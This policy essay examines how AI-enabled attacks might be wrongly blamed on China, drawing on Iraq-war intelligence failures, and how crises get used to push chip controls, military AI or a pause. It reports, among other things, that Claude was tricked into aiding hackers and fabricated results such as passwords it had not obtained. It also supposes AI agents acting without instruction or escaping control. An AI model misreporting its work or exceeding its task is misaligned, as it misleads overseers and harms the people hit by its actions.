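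People have made this kind of mistake without a chatbot. In 1993 American officials said a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks. Saudi officials then searched it with American advisers present and found none of the ingredients.

One of CNN's sources said AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". The error about Iraq's aluminium tubes also began with goods that could have had an innocent use, but specialists argued about the tubes for more than a year before the war. The analyst in 2026 could get from a manifest to a finished report without having to persuade anyone else.

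Schuler notes that the familiar layout apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. The word "credible", applied to Curveball in the October 2002 estimate, similarly made his claims look more reliable than they were. A standard format is useful because readers can normally infer from it that analysts have taken certain steps. If software can produce the format without those steps, readers can no longer make that inference.

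Mixing sources probably made this worse. A reader who sees public records and intercepted signals cited for one conclusion may assume that each supports it separately. Here the chatbot had connected them, so the conclusion was no more reliable than that connection.

The analyst may not have been unusually careless. In January 2026 researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using chatbots spend less and less time checking the answers, and rely on them even when they know the answers are wrong. Defense One reported this in March, along with a Princeton paper that found chatbots give users false confidence by agreeing with them. A chatbot is therefore a poor second opinion for an analyst who already suspects a ship.

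Officials found the error by rechecking the source material behind the report. Some people did that before the Iraq war too. The Defense Intelligence Agency doubted al-Libi's story within weeks, and a CIA officer argued in December 2002 that nobody had properly checked Curveball, but the government still used both men's claims.

Several differences may explain why the check worked in 2026. The Americans held the raw intelligence themselves, whereas before the Iraq War the Germans would not let the CIA question Curveball. No president had spent months telling the public what was on the ship. A boarding party would also have found out what it carried within hours, so whoever gave the order risked quick embarrassment. An official who blames China for a cyberattack does not face the same risk, because no physical search could quickly disprove the claim.

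### Why the culprit is hard to identify

Attribution means establishing who or what caused an attack or incident. Suppose software controlled by AI shuts down part of the American power grid and investigators suspect China. At least five explanations could fit what the power company sees.

| Possible cause | Why it might look like a Chinese state attack | What would help to tell |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese government agency | It is one | Intercepted orders, human sources, links to earlier operations |
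| Criminals using a state's tools | The code matches that state's earlier attacks | Ransom demands, payments, their other victims |
| Someone running a stolen model | The model points to its developer or to the suspected thief | Evidence of the theft and of who has copies |
| An accident | The damage is to an important target | Records of recent changes and of the task the system had |
| An AI system acting without instruction | It takes the steps a human attacker would take | A full log of its instructions and actions |

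Investigators of ordinary cyberattacks already face the first few problems. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. It spread using a method that the US National Security Agency had developed and somebody had leaked. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. Anyone who assumed that the method's developer was the attacker would have accused the United States.

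Attackers also plant false clues. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea copied features of North Korean software. The United States eventually charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

AI weakens some of the clues that investigators normally use to identify an attacker, such as reused code, mistakes typical of speakers of a particular language, and activity that follows the working day in a particular city. A model can write new code for each target, write fluent English, and work all night. Identifying the model doesn't help much either if anyone can download it, as with many Chinese models.

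Some invented numbers show how little a Chinese model would prove. Suppose investigators start by thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the Chinese state was responsible. They then discover that the attacker used a Chinese model. If Chinese state hackers would do so 90 percent of the time and everyone else 60 percent of the time, because the model is good and free, the chance becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66, or about 27 percent.

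A headline reading "Chinese AI attacked the grid" would be accurate and would still leave China more likely innocent than guilty.

Under the last two explanations in the table, a person may have started the system for a harmless purpose. To the victim, an AI agent that breaks into a network because it misunderstood its task can look exactly like one that somebody ordered to break in. The evidence of intent is in the instructions, which the victim does not have. Even if the instructions turn out to be Chinese, they might show that a Chinese company lost control of its software, which would be a serious matter between the two governments but not an act of war.

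People can also blame AI too quickly. When an American missile killed more than 150 people at an Iranian elementary school in early 2026, critics soon suspected AI, partly because the Pentagon was publicly quarrelling with Anthropic at the time. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others familiar with the bombing who said people had made the mistake. Six months later, three senators were still citing public reports that an AI targeting system had used outdated map data in a strike at Minab, apparently the same strike.

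Both accounts could be true. If people failed to update a database and a machine then used it to select targets, an investigator who must blame either humans or AI will leave out part of the explanation. Requiring a human to check the machine also does little good if few people know how. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, thought a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, he also described targeting as a career that had withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

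### Practising the response

On 22 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran a tabletop exercise in which members of Congress discussed what they would do as a fictional crisis unfolded. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, reports that representatives weighed how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure.

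This is worthwhile practice, since legislators would have to make such choices quickly. But if players know that the attacks are Chinese, they learn how to respond to China without learning how to find out whether China was responsible. The setting, a crisis over Taiwan, also matters because Chinese involvement would be quite likely from the start, so a criminal gang or a third country could launch an attack and expect China to be blamed.

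To practise attribution, organisers could give several groups of players the same opening evidence but a different hidden cause. The cause would be a Chinese agency for one group, a criminal gang for another and a malfunctioning American system for a third. They would then release more evidence slowly and record when each group settled on a culprit and whether it changed its mind. If all the groups chose the same retaliation before the evidence diverged, their choice cannot have depended on who was responsible.

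### The company as witness

In many AI incidents, a company would hold the best evidence. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can see what a user typed, what the model did and sometimes how the user paid. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that someone linked to Iran had used Claude to gather material for targeting American naval forces. According to Schuler, Claude helped the user research weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals and build software that tracked the ships from public information. The navy could hardly have learned this by watching its own networks, because much of the work used public websites.

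If the same person had used a downloaded model on a private computer, no company would have had a record. The incidents companies report are therefore a biased sample, and they tend to involve American models because American companies monitor how their models are used.

The company is also an interested party. In its November 2025 report on the spying campaign that used Claude, Anthropic expressed high confidence that the Chinese state was responsible, but published little about why. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Other specialists complained that it lacked the technical details, such as network addresses and file signatures, that security firms usually publish so that others can look for the same intruders.

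Anthropic has a reasonable defence. Explaining how it recognised the hackers would have helped them, and addresses are less useful when attackers rely on common tools. The company also admitted that the hackers had tricked its model, Claude, and that Claude had often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work. A company inventing a story to advertise its product would probably have left out these failures.

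These points support some parts of the report more than others. Anthropic had little to gain by admitting that criminals or spies had misused Claude, so that admission is easy to believe. But it did have something to gain by blaming China, because a company looks less negligent if a powerful state attacked it than if a few criminals did, and Anthropic had long favoured tighter chip controls on China. This does not make the attribution wrong, and the company may well have shown governments better evidence in private. But the public had only Anthropic's word for the attribution, which was the part of the report with the greatest political consequences.

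An earlier case shows how an outside body can test a company's account of its own failure. In 2023 hackers linked to China read senior American officials' email through Microsoft's cloud service. The State Department discovered the intrusion using detailed logs it had paid extra for. That September, Microsoft said it had probably found out how the hackers had stolen a crucial digital key. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts, repeatedly asked about this explanation. In November Microsoft admitted to the board that its statement was inaccurate, but it did not correct the statement publicly until March 2024, shortly before the board published its report.

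The board had no power to demand documents, so it depended on Microsoft's cooperation. It still got a correction that customers and journalists had not obtained. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies.

### Another missile gap?

Whether investigators conclude that China carried out an attack depends partly on whether they think it could have. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, US intelligence agencies, using photographs from the first spy satellites, had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, fewer than the United States had.

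Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, applies the missile-gap comparison to people who say that China would win the AI race if the United States slowed its own development, and argues that they misread Beijing's capabilities. China's shortage of computing power supports his argument. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, believes export controls have made it harder for China to compete on equal terms (CNAS, 2026). Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (April 2026) also put the American military ahead overall, though one analyst in Taiwan thought China might lead in AI for drone swarms.

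Estimates of the lead vary widely. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* gives a lead of three to six months over Chinese models that anyone can download, and cites a broader estimate of about seven months from Epoch AI, a research group. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy* gives two or three months. Comparisons of public models can also miss systems that few people can use, such as Anthropic's Mythos.

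The difference matters for Vagle's argument because if American developers paused for three months while China carried on at the same speed, a seven-month lead would shrink to four months, but a lead of two or three months would disappear. This assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. To the extent that Chinese companies advance by copying American models, as CNAS believes, a pause would slow them too and the lead would shrink by less.

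Vagle's critics would do better to point to what Chinese systems can do than to dispute how many months behind they are. *Red Lines*, which CNAS also published, argues that officials should judge the systems by both measures, and finds that they can already contribute meaningfully to hacking operations. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, one speaker says that even a steady gap of six to nine months becomes a concern once models pass certain levels of ability. This is right, because a country that trails by seven months can still attack a power grid if its models are good enough.

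But *Red Lines* mixes different dangers. It reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models are twelve times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. That is a good reason for an American hospital not to use them, but it does not show that the Chinese state is more capable or more likely to attack.

The missile gap comparison works best for things that outsiders cannot inspect. Foreigners cannot test what the Chinese army has built, just as they could not test Soviet missiles, though anyone can download a Chinese model and test it. *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the armed services and intelligence committees, said in December 2026 that China had been adding AI, faster than "we could have imagined", to the networks that find and track targets. Rounds sees secret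 intelligence and may be correct. Still, the public can conclude from his surprise only that earlier expectations were too low. The Chinese system could exceed those expectations and still be worse than the American one.

An estimate of a suspect's capabilities cannot establish that the suspect was responsible. In 2002 the agencies sometimes reasoned from what Iraq could have done to what it had done, most obviously with its chemical stocks. If investigators know that China can shut down a grid, they should keep it on the list of suspects, along with everyone else who can.

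### Safeguards for the evidence

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, responded to the ship story by asking for investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter, which calls for standards ensuring that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". Nobody can guarantee that, just as the CIA could not guarantee reports free of human errors. But agencies could at least agree on a common standard for checking what their tools produce. According to CNN, different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools and have no such standard.

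Under such a standard, analysts would use a chatbot to find evidence but never treat it as a source. The analyst would keep the question, the answer and the documents the chatbot used, and a second person would trace each important claim back to an original record before the report went out. This check would probably take less time than sending aircraft after a ship. Curveball's reports never had this kind of source validation.

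Agencies would also need to know which of them had used the same model. If analysts at three agencies put the same intercepts into the same chatbot and get the same wrong answer, their answers count as one opinion, as did the conclusions of the Western services that relied on Curveball. A former senior official told CNN that the government's own chatbots are mostly copies of commercial ones, so agencies whose tools have different names may still make the same mistakes.

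In an AI crisis, a public finding of blame should name the agencies that disagree and give their reasons, so that the people deciding know about the dissent. The 2002 white paper on Iraq's weapons did not name the dissenting agencies. The finding should also show whether the agencies in the majority rely on the same evidence. One might blame China because of the AI model used and reject the evidence about the targets, while another accepts the evidence about the targets and rejects the evidence about the model. Treating the two as in agreement would repeat the mistake that produced the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program.

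Outsiders should be able to examine the data, but publishing all of it would often expose private conversations or help attackers. A company could instead preserve its logs after a serious incident and let a small group of cleared experts study them. Some should come from outside both the company and the agencies, and all of them should be able to publish a disagreement. The Microsoft case suggests that they also need legal power to demand records. Companies will reasonably object that this exposes their secrets, but they already give outside auditors confidential financial records. China would be unlikely to accept the verdict of a purely American panel, so experts from a country that both sides trust could help, as the Saudis did with the *Yinhe*.

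Finally, officials should decide who was responsible before they decide how to respond, and different people should make the two decisions. In September 2001 Rumsfeld asked whether the information was good enough to hit Saddam, which combined the question of guilt with the choice of response. An attribution team that does not know which retaliation the White House prefers has less reason to adjust its findings to support it. The team would report how likely each explanation was, and elected leaders would choose a response. They might reasonably act on a 60 percent probability if waiting was dangerous, but they would have to defend that decision without claiming certainty.

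An attack may continue while investigators argue over who is to blame, but much of the urgent work can proceed without an answer. Engineers can disconnect damaged systems, developers can suspend the accounts involved, and companies can repair the weakness, whether the cause was the Chinese military or a faulty American program. Retaliation requires knowing who was responsible, and it can usually wait longer.

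The finding should also include a date by which the people who wrote it must review it. The agencies apparently never reviewed the October 2002 estimate after the inspectors returned to Iraq.

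## What a crisis blamed on China could be used to justify

Elected leaders would probably have to respond to a serious AI attack before investigators had finished, and they would mostly choose among measures already drafted. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety research group Redwood Research, cited Iraq as a warning about how they might choose.

Shlegeris argued in 2025 that several factions were competing over American foreign policy before September 2001 and none was dominant. The attacks seemed to confirm the outlook of officials who saw hostile governments as a danger and wanted to use American power against them, even though the attacks were not evidence against Iraq. Those officials gained influence and largely chose the response, although few voters had been asking for an invasion. Shlegeris thinks an AI disaster on the scale of 11 September could similarly lead to policies that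 look extreme and do little to address what happened.

Shlegeris, who was not thinking mainly of China, gave the example of a terrible case of misuse that empowers people who worry mostly about AI systems taking over the world. He works on that danger himself, so he was partly warning people on his own side that they might suddenly gain power and use it badly.

### Replies to the argument

One critic thought the Iraq War needed no special explanation, because the United States has fought many wars. Shlegeris answered that most of the large ones, such as Korea and the Gulf War, were responses to another country's aggression. The critic pointed to the Bay of Pigs, Grenada and Panama. These cases show that the United States can attack a weak state without a shock like 11 September, but they were far smaller than the invasion of Iraq. Advocates of that invasion had failed to get it before the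 attacks.

Another reply was that an AI disaster might have no enemy behind it, like the 2018 collapse of a motorway bridge in Genoa, which killed 43 people. Italians blamed the company that ran the bridge, but nobody could accuse a sceptic of siding with an enemy. The comparison seems right for a malfunction. But if officials blamed China, there would be an enemy, and doubters could face the same pressure as opponents of the Iraq war did.

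Others stressed that officials in a crisis use whatever ideas are available. Fifteen of the nineteen hijackers were Saudi, but nobody had a plan ready for attacking Saudi Arabia, because the American economy depended on its oil. A shock therefore removes only some political limits.

Redirecting a shock toward an existing aim can produce a good measure, as it did with the drug thalidomide. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, while an American regulator kept it off the US market under existing law. In 1962 Congress used the scandal to pass a bill that had grown out of complaints about drug prices. Among other things, the new law made companies prove that their drugs worked. That requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative, but few people today would repeal it. Backers of a redirected measure still have to justify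 it on other grounds, because the shock is not evidence for it.

David Manheim, a policy researcher, concluded that people should write clear plans now for governing AI after a serious warning. He thought such plans could be extremely valuable and that very little good work on them existed. Kingdon's account of policy windows supports him, but a plan helps only if officials use it. Before the invasion, the State Department's Future of Iraq Project planned for Iraq after Saddam, but the Pentagon, which ran the occupation, largely ignored its work.

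### Six days in 2027

Suppose that early in 2027 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) break into software that many American hospitals and power companies share. On Monday sixty hospitals lose their patient records and turn ambulances away, and parts of three states lose electricity. By Wednesday doctors have linked eleven deaths to delayed care. On Thursday unnamed officials tell reporters that the agents ran on a Chinese model, and on Saturday the president blames China. Engineers restore most systems within ten days, but investigators need four months to find out who instructed the agents, if anyone did.

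An accusation against China would be easy to believe. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Chinese hackers got into American power grids and water systems during the Biden years, in intrusions investigators called Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. A reasonable official would suspect China at once and might be right, although the use of a Chinese AI model would by itself be weak evidence that China was responsible.

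Who was blamed would also influence which faction benefited. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes three outlooks among experts. Some expect the first country with sufficiently advanced AI to overpower all the others. Some expect humanity to lose control of such systems. The rest expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the world order. Each group could have predicted an attack on hospitals, so the attack alone would hardly favour any of them. A finding that China was responsible would help people who want America to win an AI race, while a finding that an American agent had escaped control would help people who want to stop the race.

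### Three tests

Legislators could ask three questions about any measure that its backers attach to the crisis:

- Would it have prevented this attack or limited the damage?
- Did its backers want it the day before?
- Would it still make sense if the blame turned out to be wrong?

| Measure | Prevented or limited the attack? | Wanted the day before? | Sensible if China is innocent? |
|---|---|---|---|
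| Ban on selling the best chips to China | Hardly | Yes | Yes, for other reasons |
| Faster approval of data centres | No | Yes | Perhaps, for other reasons |
| AI agents throughout the armed forces | Only if they defended civilian networks | Yes | Less so if an agent had malfunctioned |
| Testing, record-keeping and incident reports | Possibly, if an American company ran the model | Yes | Yes |
| Pause in training stronger models | Hardly | Yes | Yes, especially if the agents acted on their own |
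| Offline records and manual controls | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The middle column has the same answer in every row, so earlier support for a measure cannot discredit it. That support is a reason to check the claim that the attack proved the measure necessary, since its backers would probably have made a similar claim about a different attack.

These tests could be too narrow, because one attack can reveal a wider danger. After September 2001 it was sensible to protect ports as well as airliners. Legislators should also consider whether a measure might stop similar attacks, but they should ask for evidence that those attacks are likely. Bush's officials mostly lacked such evidence when they warned that Saddam might arm terrorists.

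### Chip controls

In early December 2026 Congress was close to adding three chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, sets out what they would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres.
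- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese one.

The Overwatch Act has backers from both parties. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Senate version in April (FDD Action, 2026, an advocacy group that supports the bill). The House version dates from December 2025, when Trump was preparing to allow sales of the H200 chip (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval*, 2025). An earlier Banks bill, which would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones, passed the Senate in 2025 (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), but Nvidia successfully lobbied to keep it out of that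 year's defence bill.

A scandal then helped the new bills. Congress was investigating Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. On 3 December, Huang told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). That day Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

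*The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) presents the scandal as a policy window. Some of the legislation does fit the scandal, since tracking chips addresses smuggling and limiting remote use addresses another way around the rules. But the restrictions on Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines have little to do with how Nvidia's chips reached China.

If the bills became law before a crisis, their supporters could use the crisis to demand a longer ban, or one that also covered the H200. They would argue that American chips had trained the model that shut down American hospitals. That might be true, but new controls could not delete a model that people had already downloaded, and running it would take few chips. If the attackers used 300 agents that each needed one chip for two weeks, they would need 300 chips, which they could rent in almost any country.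 Many chips are also already in China, where Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced ones in a single recent quarter.

Controls might still delay a more dangerous Chinese model. That argument would be just as strong if a criminal gang had attacked the hospitals, so its supporters can make it without citing the attack.

### The compute buildout

Private companies pay for most of the compute buildout, so a crisis would mainly help them get permits, electricity and relief from regulation. Trump ordered faster federal permits for data centres in July 2025. The House had voted that May to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the moratorium did not become law. Its backers could revive it quickly. The Overwatch Act would direct the Commerce Department to write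 an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy".

The existing public case would need little change after an attack. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott describes a global race to develop AI and adds, "Losing this race is not an option." Abiri quotes OpenAI warning that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030".

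More data centres would not have kept the hospitals open. The best argument for them is that defenders need AI too. Officials at the National Security Agency (NSA) said that without Anthropic's Mythos it would be much harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. But hospitals could use existing models for this, and many would lack the staff and money to replace vulnerable equipment even after a model had found the faults. A data centre started after the attack would also open too late to help in the emergency.

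Abiri argues that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if a lead lasts, the rules slow companies down, and going faster makes the country safer. He doubts all three, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. But that figure also supports the case for speed, because in a close race America could lose its lead after even a small delay. His doubt that going faster makes the country safer is the most relevant to the hospitals, because if an American agent had malfunctioned, weaker rules for American developers would make another such failure more likely.

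### Military AI

The Pentagon already spends billions on AI, and the administration wants $1.5 trillion for defence in fiscal year 2027. MeriTalk reports that $350 billion of this would come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Most of the money is not for AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) shows that the Senate's regular defence spending bill was still a committee draft in mid-November, so an attack early in 2027 could come while Congress was still arguing about defence spending.

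The Senate's version of the NDAA would have the Pentagon prepare to use AI agents "at scale and speed", according to Breaking Defense (2026). It would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* calls the first new combatant command since 2019. An early draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a plan to deploy new models rapidly.

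The same legislation contains safeguards. The Senate bill would write into law a review of autonomous weapons, with standards for human judgment and testing, a list of prohibited uses and a central record of incidents. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) attributes much of this to two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and notes that the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

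After the attack, supporters would say that people are too slow to stop AI agents and that only other agents can. This is plausible for defending networks, but it does not justify drone swarms. Even for networks, the armed forces do not run the computers of most hospitals or power companies. If the investigation found that an agent had misunderstood its task, the incident records and testing rules would become the most useful part of the bill. But by then, legislators in a hurry might have weakened them to get the agents into service faster.

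### Safety rules and a pause

People who worry about AI safety also have measures ready. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's June bill, *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* (U.S. Senate, 2026), concerns the Pentagon. Warren told the December hearing that the country needed to rein in "unlimited development" of AI. More than 1,300 AI workers have called for slower development.

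Rules that make companies test models for hacking ability, check customers and keep records could have limited the hospital attack if the agents had used a model on an American company's computers, but would have done almost nothing if the attackers had downloaded a Chinese model. Supporters of the rules would be tempted to say only that AI had attacked hospitals and so AI needed regulation, which is as loose as saying that China had attacked and so China must not have chips. Some other safety rules, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, are good ideas but would not protect a power grid in either case.

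A pause in training more powerful models is harder to judge. It would not have stopped these agents, because their model already existed, but it could prevent stronger ones. The case for a pause also depends on who was responsible. If an American agent had acted against its instructions, that would support a pause, although suspending similar agents would be a more direct response. If the Chinese state had ordered the attack, Americans would worry more about pausing alone, and an agreement with China would be more useful but harder to get. Campaigners for a pause would therefore have a motive to favor malfunction as the explanation, just as China hawks would have a motive to favor Chinese guilt.

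### How the situation differs from Iraq

China could hit back much harder than Iraq could. It has nuclear weapons that can reach American cities, and in 2025 it restricted exports of the rare earths that American factories need. This gives a president a strong reason not to attack. But the president may still want to be seen to act, which would make chip controls and military spending more appealing. These measures have drawbacks too. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

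Wrongly blaming China would also be more dangerous than wrongly blaming Iraq was. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side may misjudge its own strength, and that a secret cyberattack can weaken a country before it notices. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments act hastily. Because China can retaliate, a deliberate war is less likely than it was with Iraq, but an accidental war would be far worse.

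Private companies own the technology, and a government that depends on it cannot easily ignore them, so they have some power to resist. In July 2026 the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, then told them within a month that they could wait. The NSA meanwhile kept using Anthropic's Mythos model. But companies mostly resist measures that cost them money. They would have less reason to oppose faster permits or new defence contracts, so these could pass more easily than chip controls or safety rules, whatever their merits.

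The division among political leaders should slow the response to such a crisis. According to Lawfare, a Republican committee chairman led the Overwatch Act, the White House AI adviser criticised it and the national security establishment praised it. In 2002, by contrast, even the doubters in Bush's cabinet accepted the aim of removing Saddam. Still, divided leaders can unite quickly. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the chip bills needed, and at the hearing he said the senators were "of one mind" on national security. The administration's quarrels have also sometimes led to abrupt orders and reversals, which are no safer than a united policy.

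Many Americans distrusted AI before any disaster. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, half said its growing use in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 10 percent said they were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed. After an attack, this distrust would make it harder to win public support for weaker rules for American companies, and easier to win it for a pause or a badly designed law.

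Americans are suspicious of China too, so leaders could direct fear of AI towards Chinese AI. In a Reagan Institute survey from December 2026, quoted in IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), 57 percent favoured strict limits on selling the most advanced chips to China and 36 percent opposed them. On a broader question, 64 percent wanted chip trade policy to put preventing a Chinese military advantage first. Banks told an audience that "over 60 per cent" opposed sending China the best chips, but that figure is closer to the result for the broader question. As with the polls about Saddam, a politician can choose the wording that suits his case. The survey suggests that voters would accept chip controls, but it does not show that they would demand them after an attack on hospitals.

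### Safeguards for the decision

Manheim's response plans would be most useful if they set out different actions for different causes. Officials can make urgent repairs before they know who was responsible, but the plans should say what evidence they need before they retaliate, restrict trade or order a pause. People who disagree about China and about AI should write the plans together, because plans written by one faction would just advance its existing agenda. A named official should have to follow the plans or publicly explain why not, so that they aren't largely ignored, as the Future of Iraq Project was.

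Congress should vote on unrelated measures separately. It has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than half a century, which makes the bill a convenient place to attach controversial proposals. The 2027 versions contain both the chip controls and a pay rise for the armed forces, so a senator who wanted to vote against only the controls would have to vote against the pay rise too. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, wants the controls left out, mainly because he thinks they would harm the American chip industry.

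Supporters of the controls can fairly respond that standalone bills often fail. Banks said at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill. As a compromise, Congress could keep the large bill but hold a recorded vote on each major addition. After an attack, it could pass aid for hospitals and power companies within days and consider chips, data centres and weapons one at a time.

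Emergency measures should also expire. The 2002 resolution authorising war with Iraq had no end date. The Trump administration cited it in 2020 to justify killing an Iranian general in Baghdad, and Congress did not repeal it until December 2025. Expiry dates offer only limited protection, however. Congress gave sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of October 2001 an end date of 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. The end date did at least let voters and legislators debate the powers after four years of experience, when they were less afraid.

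A scheduled review would make that second vote better informed. Congress would receive the investigators' updated finding on who was to blame and a separate report on what each measure had done. If the investigators withdrew their finding that China was guilty, any measure Congress had justified by it would lapse unless Congress voted for it again on other grounds. Officials often deliver such reports late. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a remedy the Senate already uses on the Pentagon: restricting officials' travel until they have done what the law requires.
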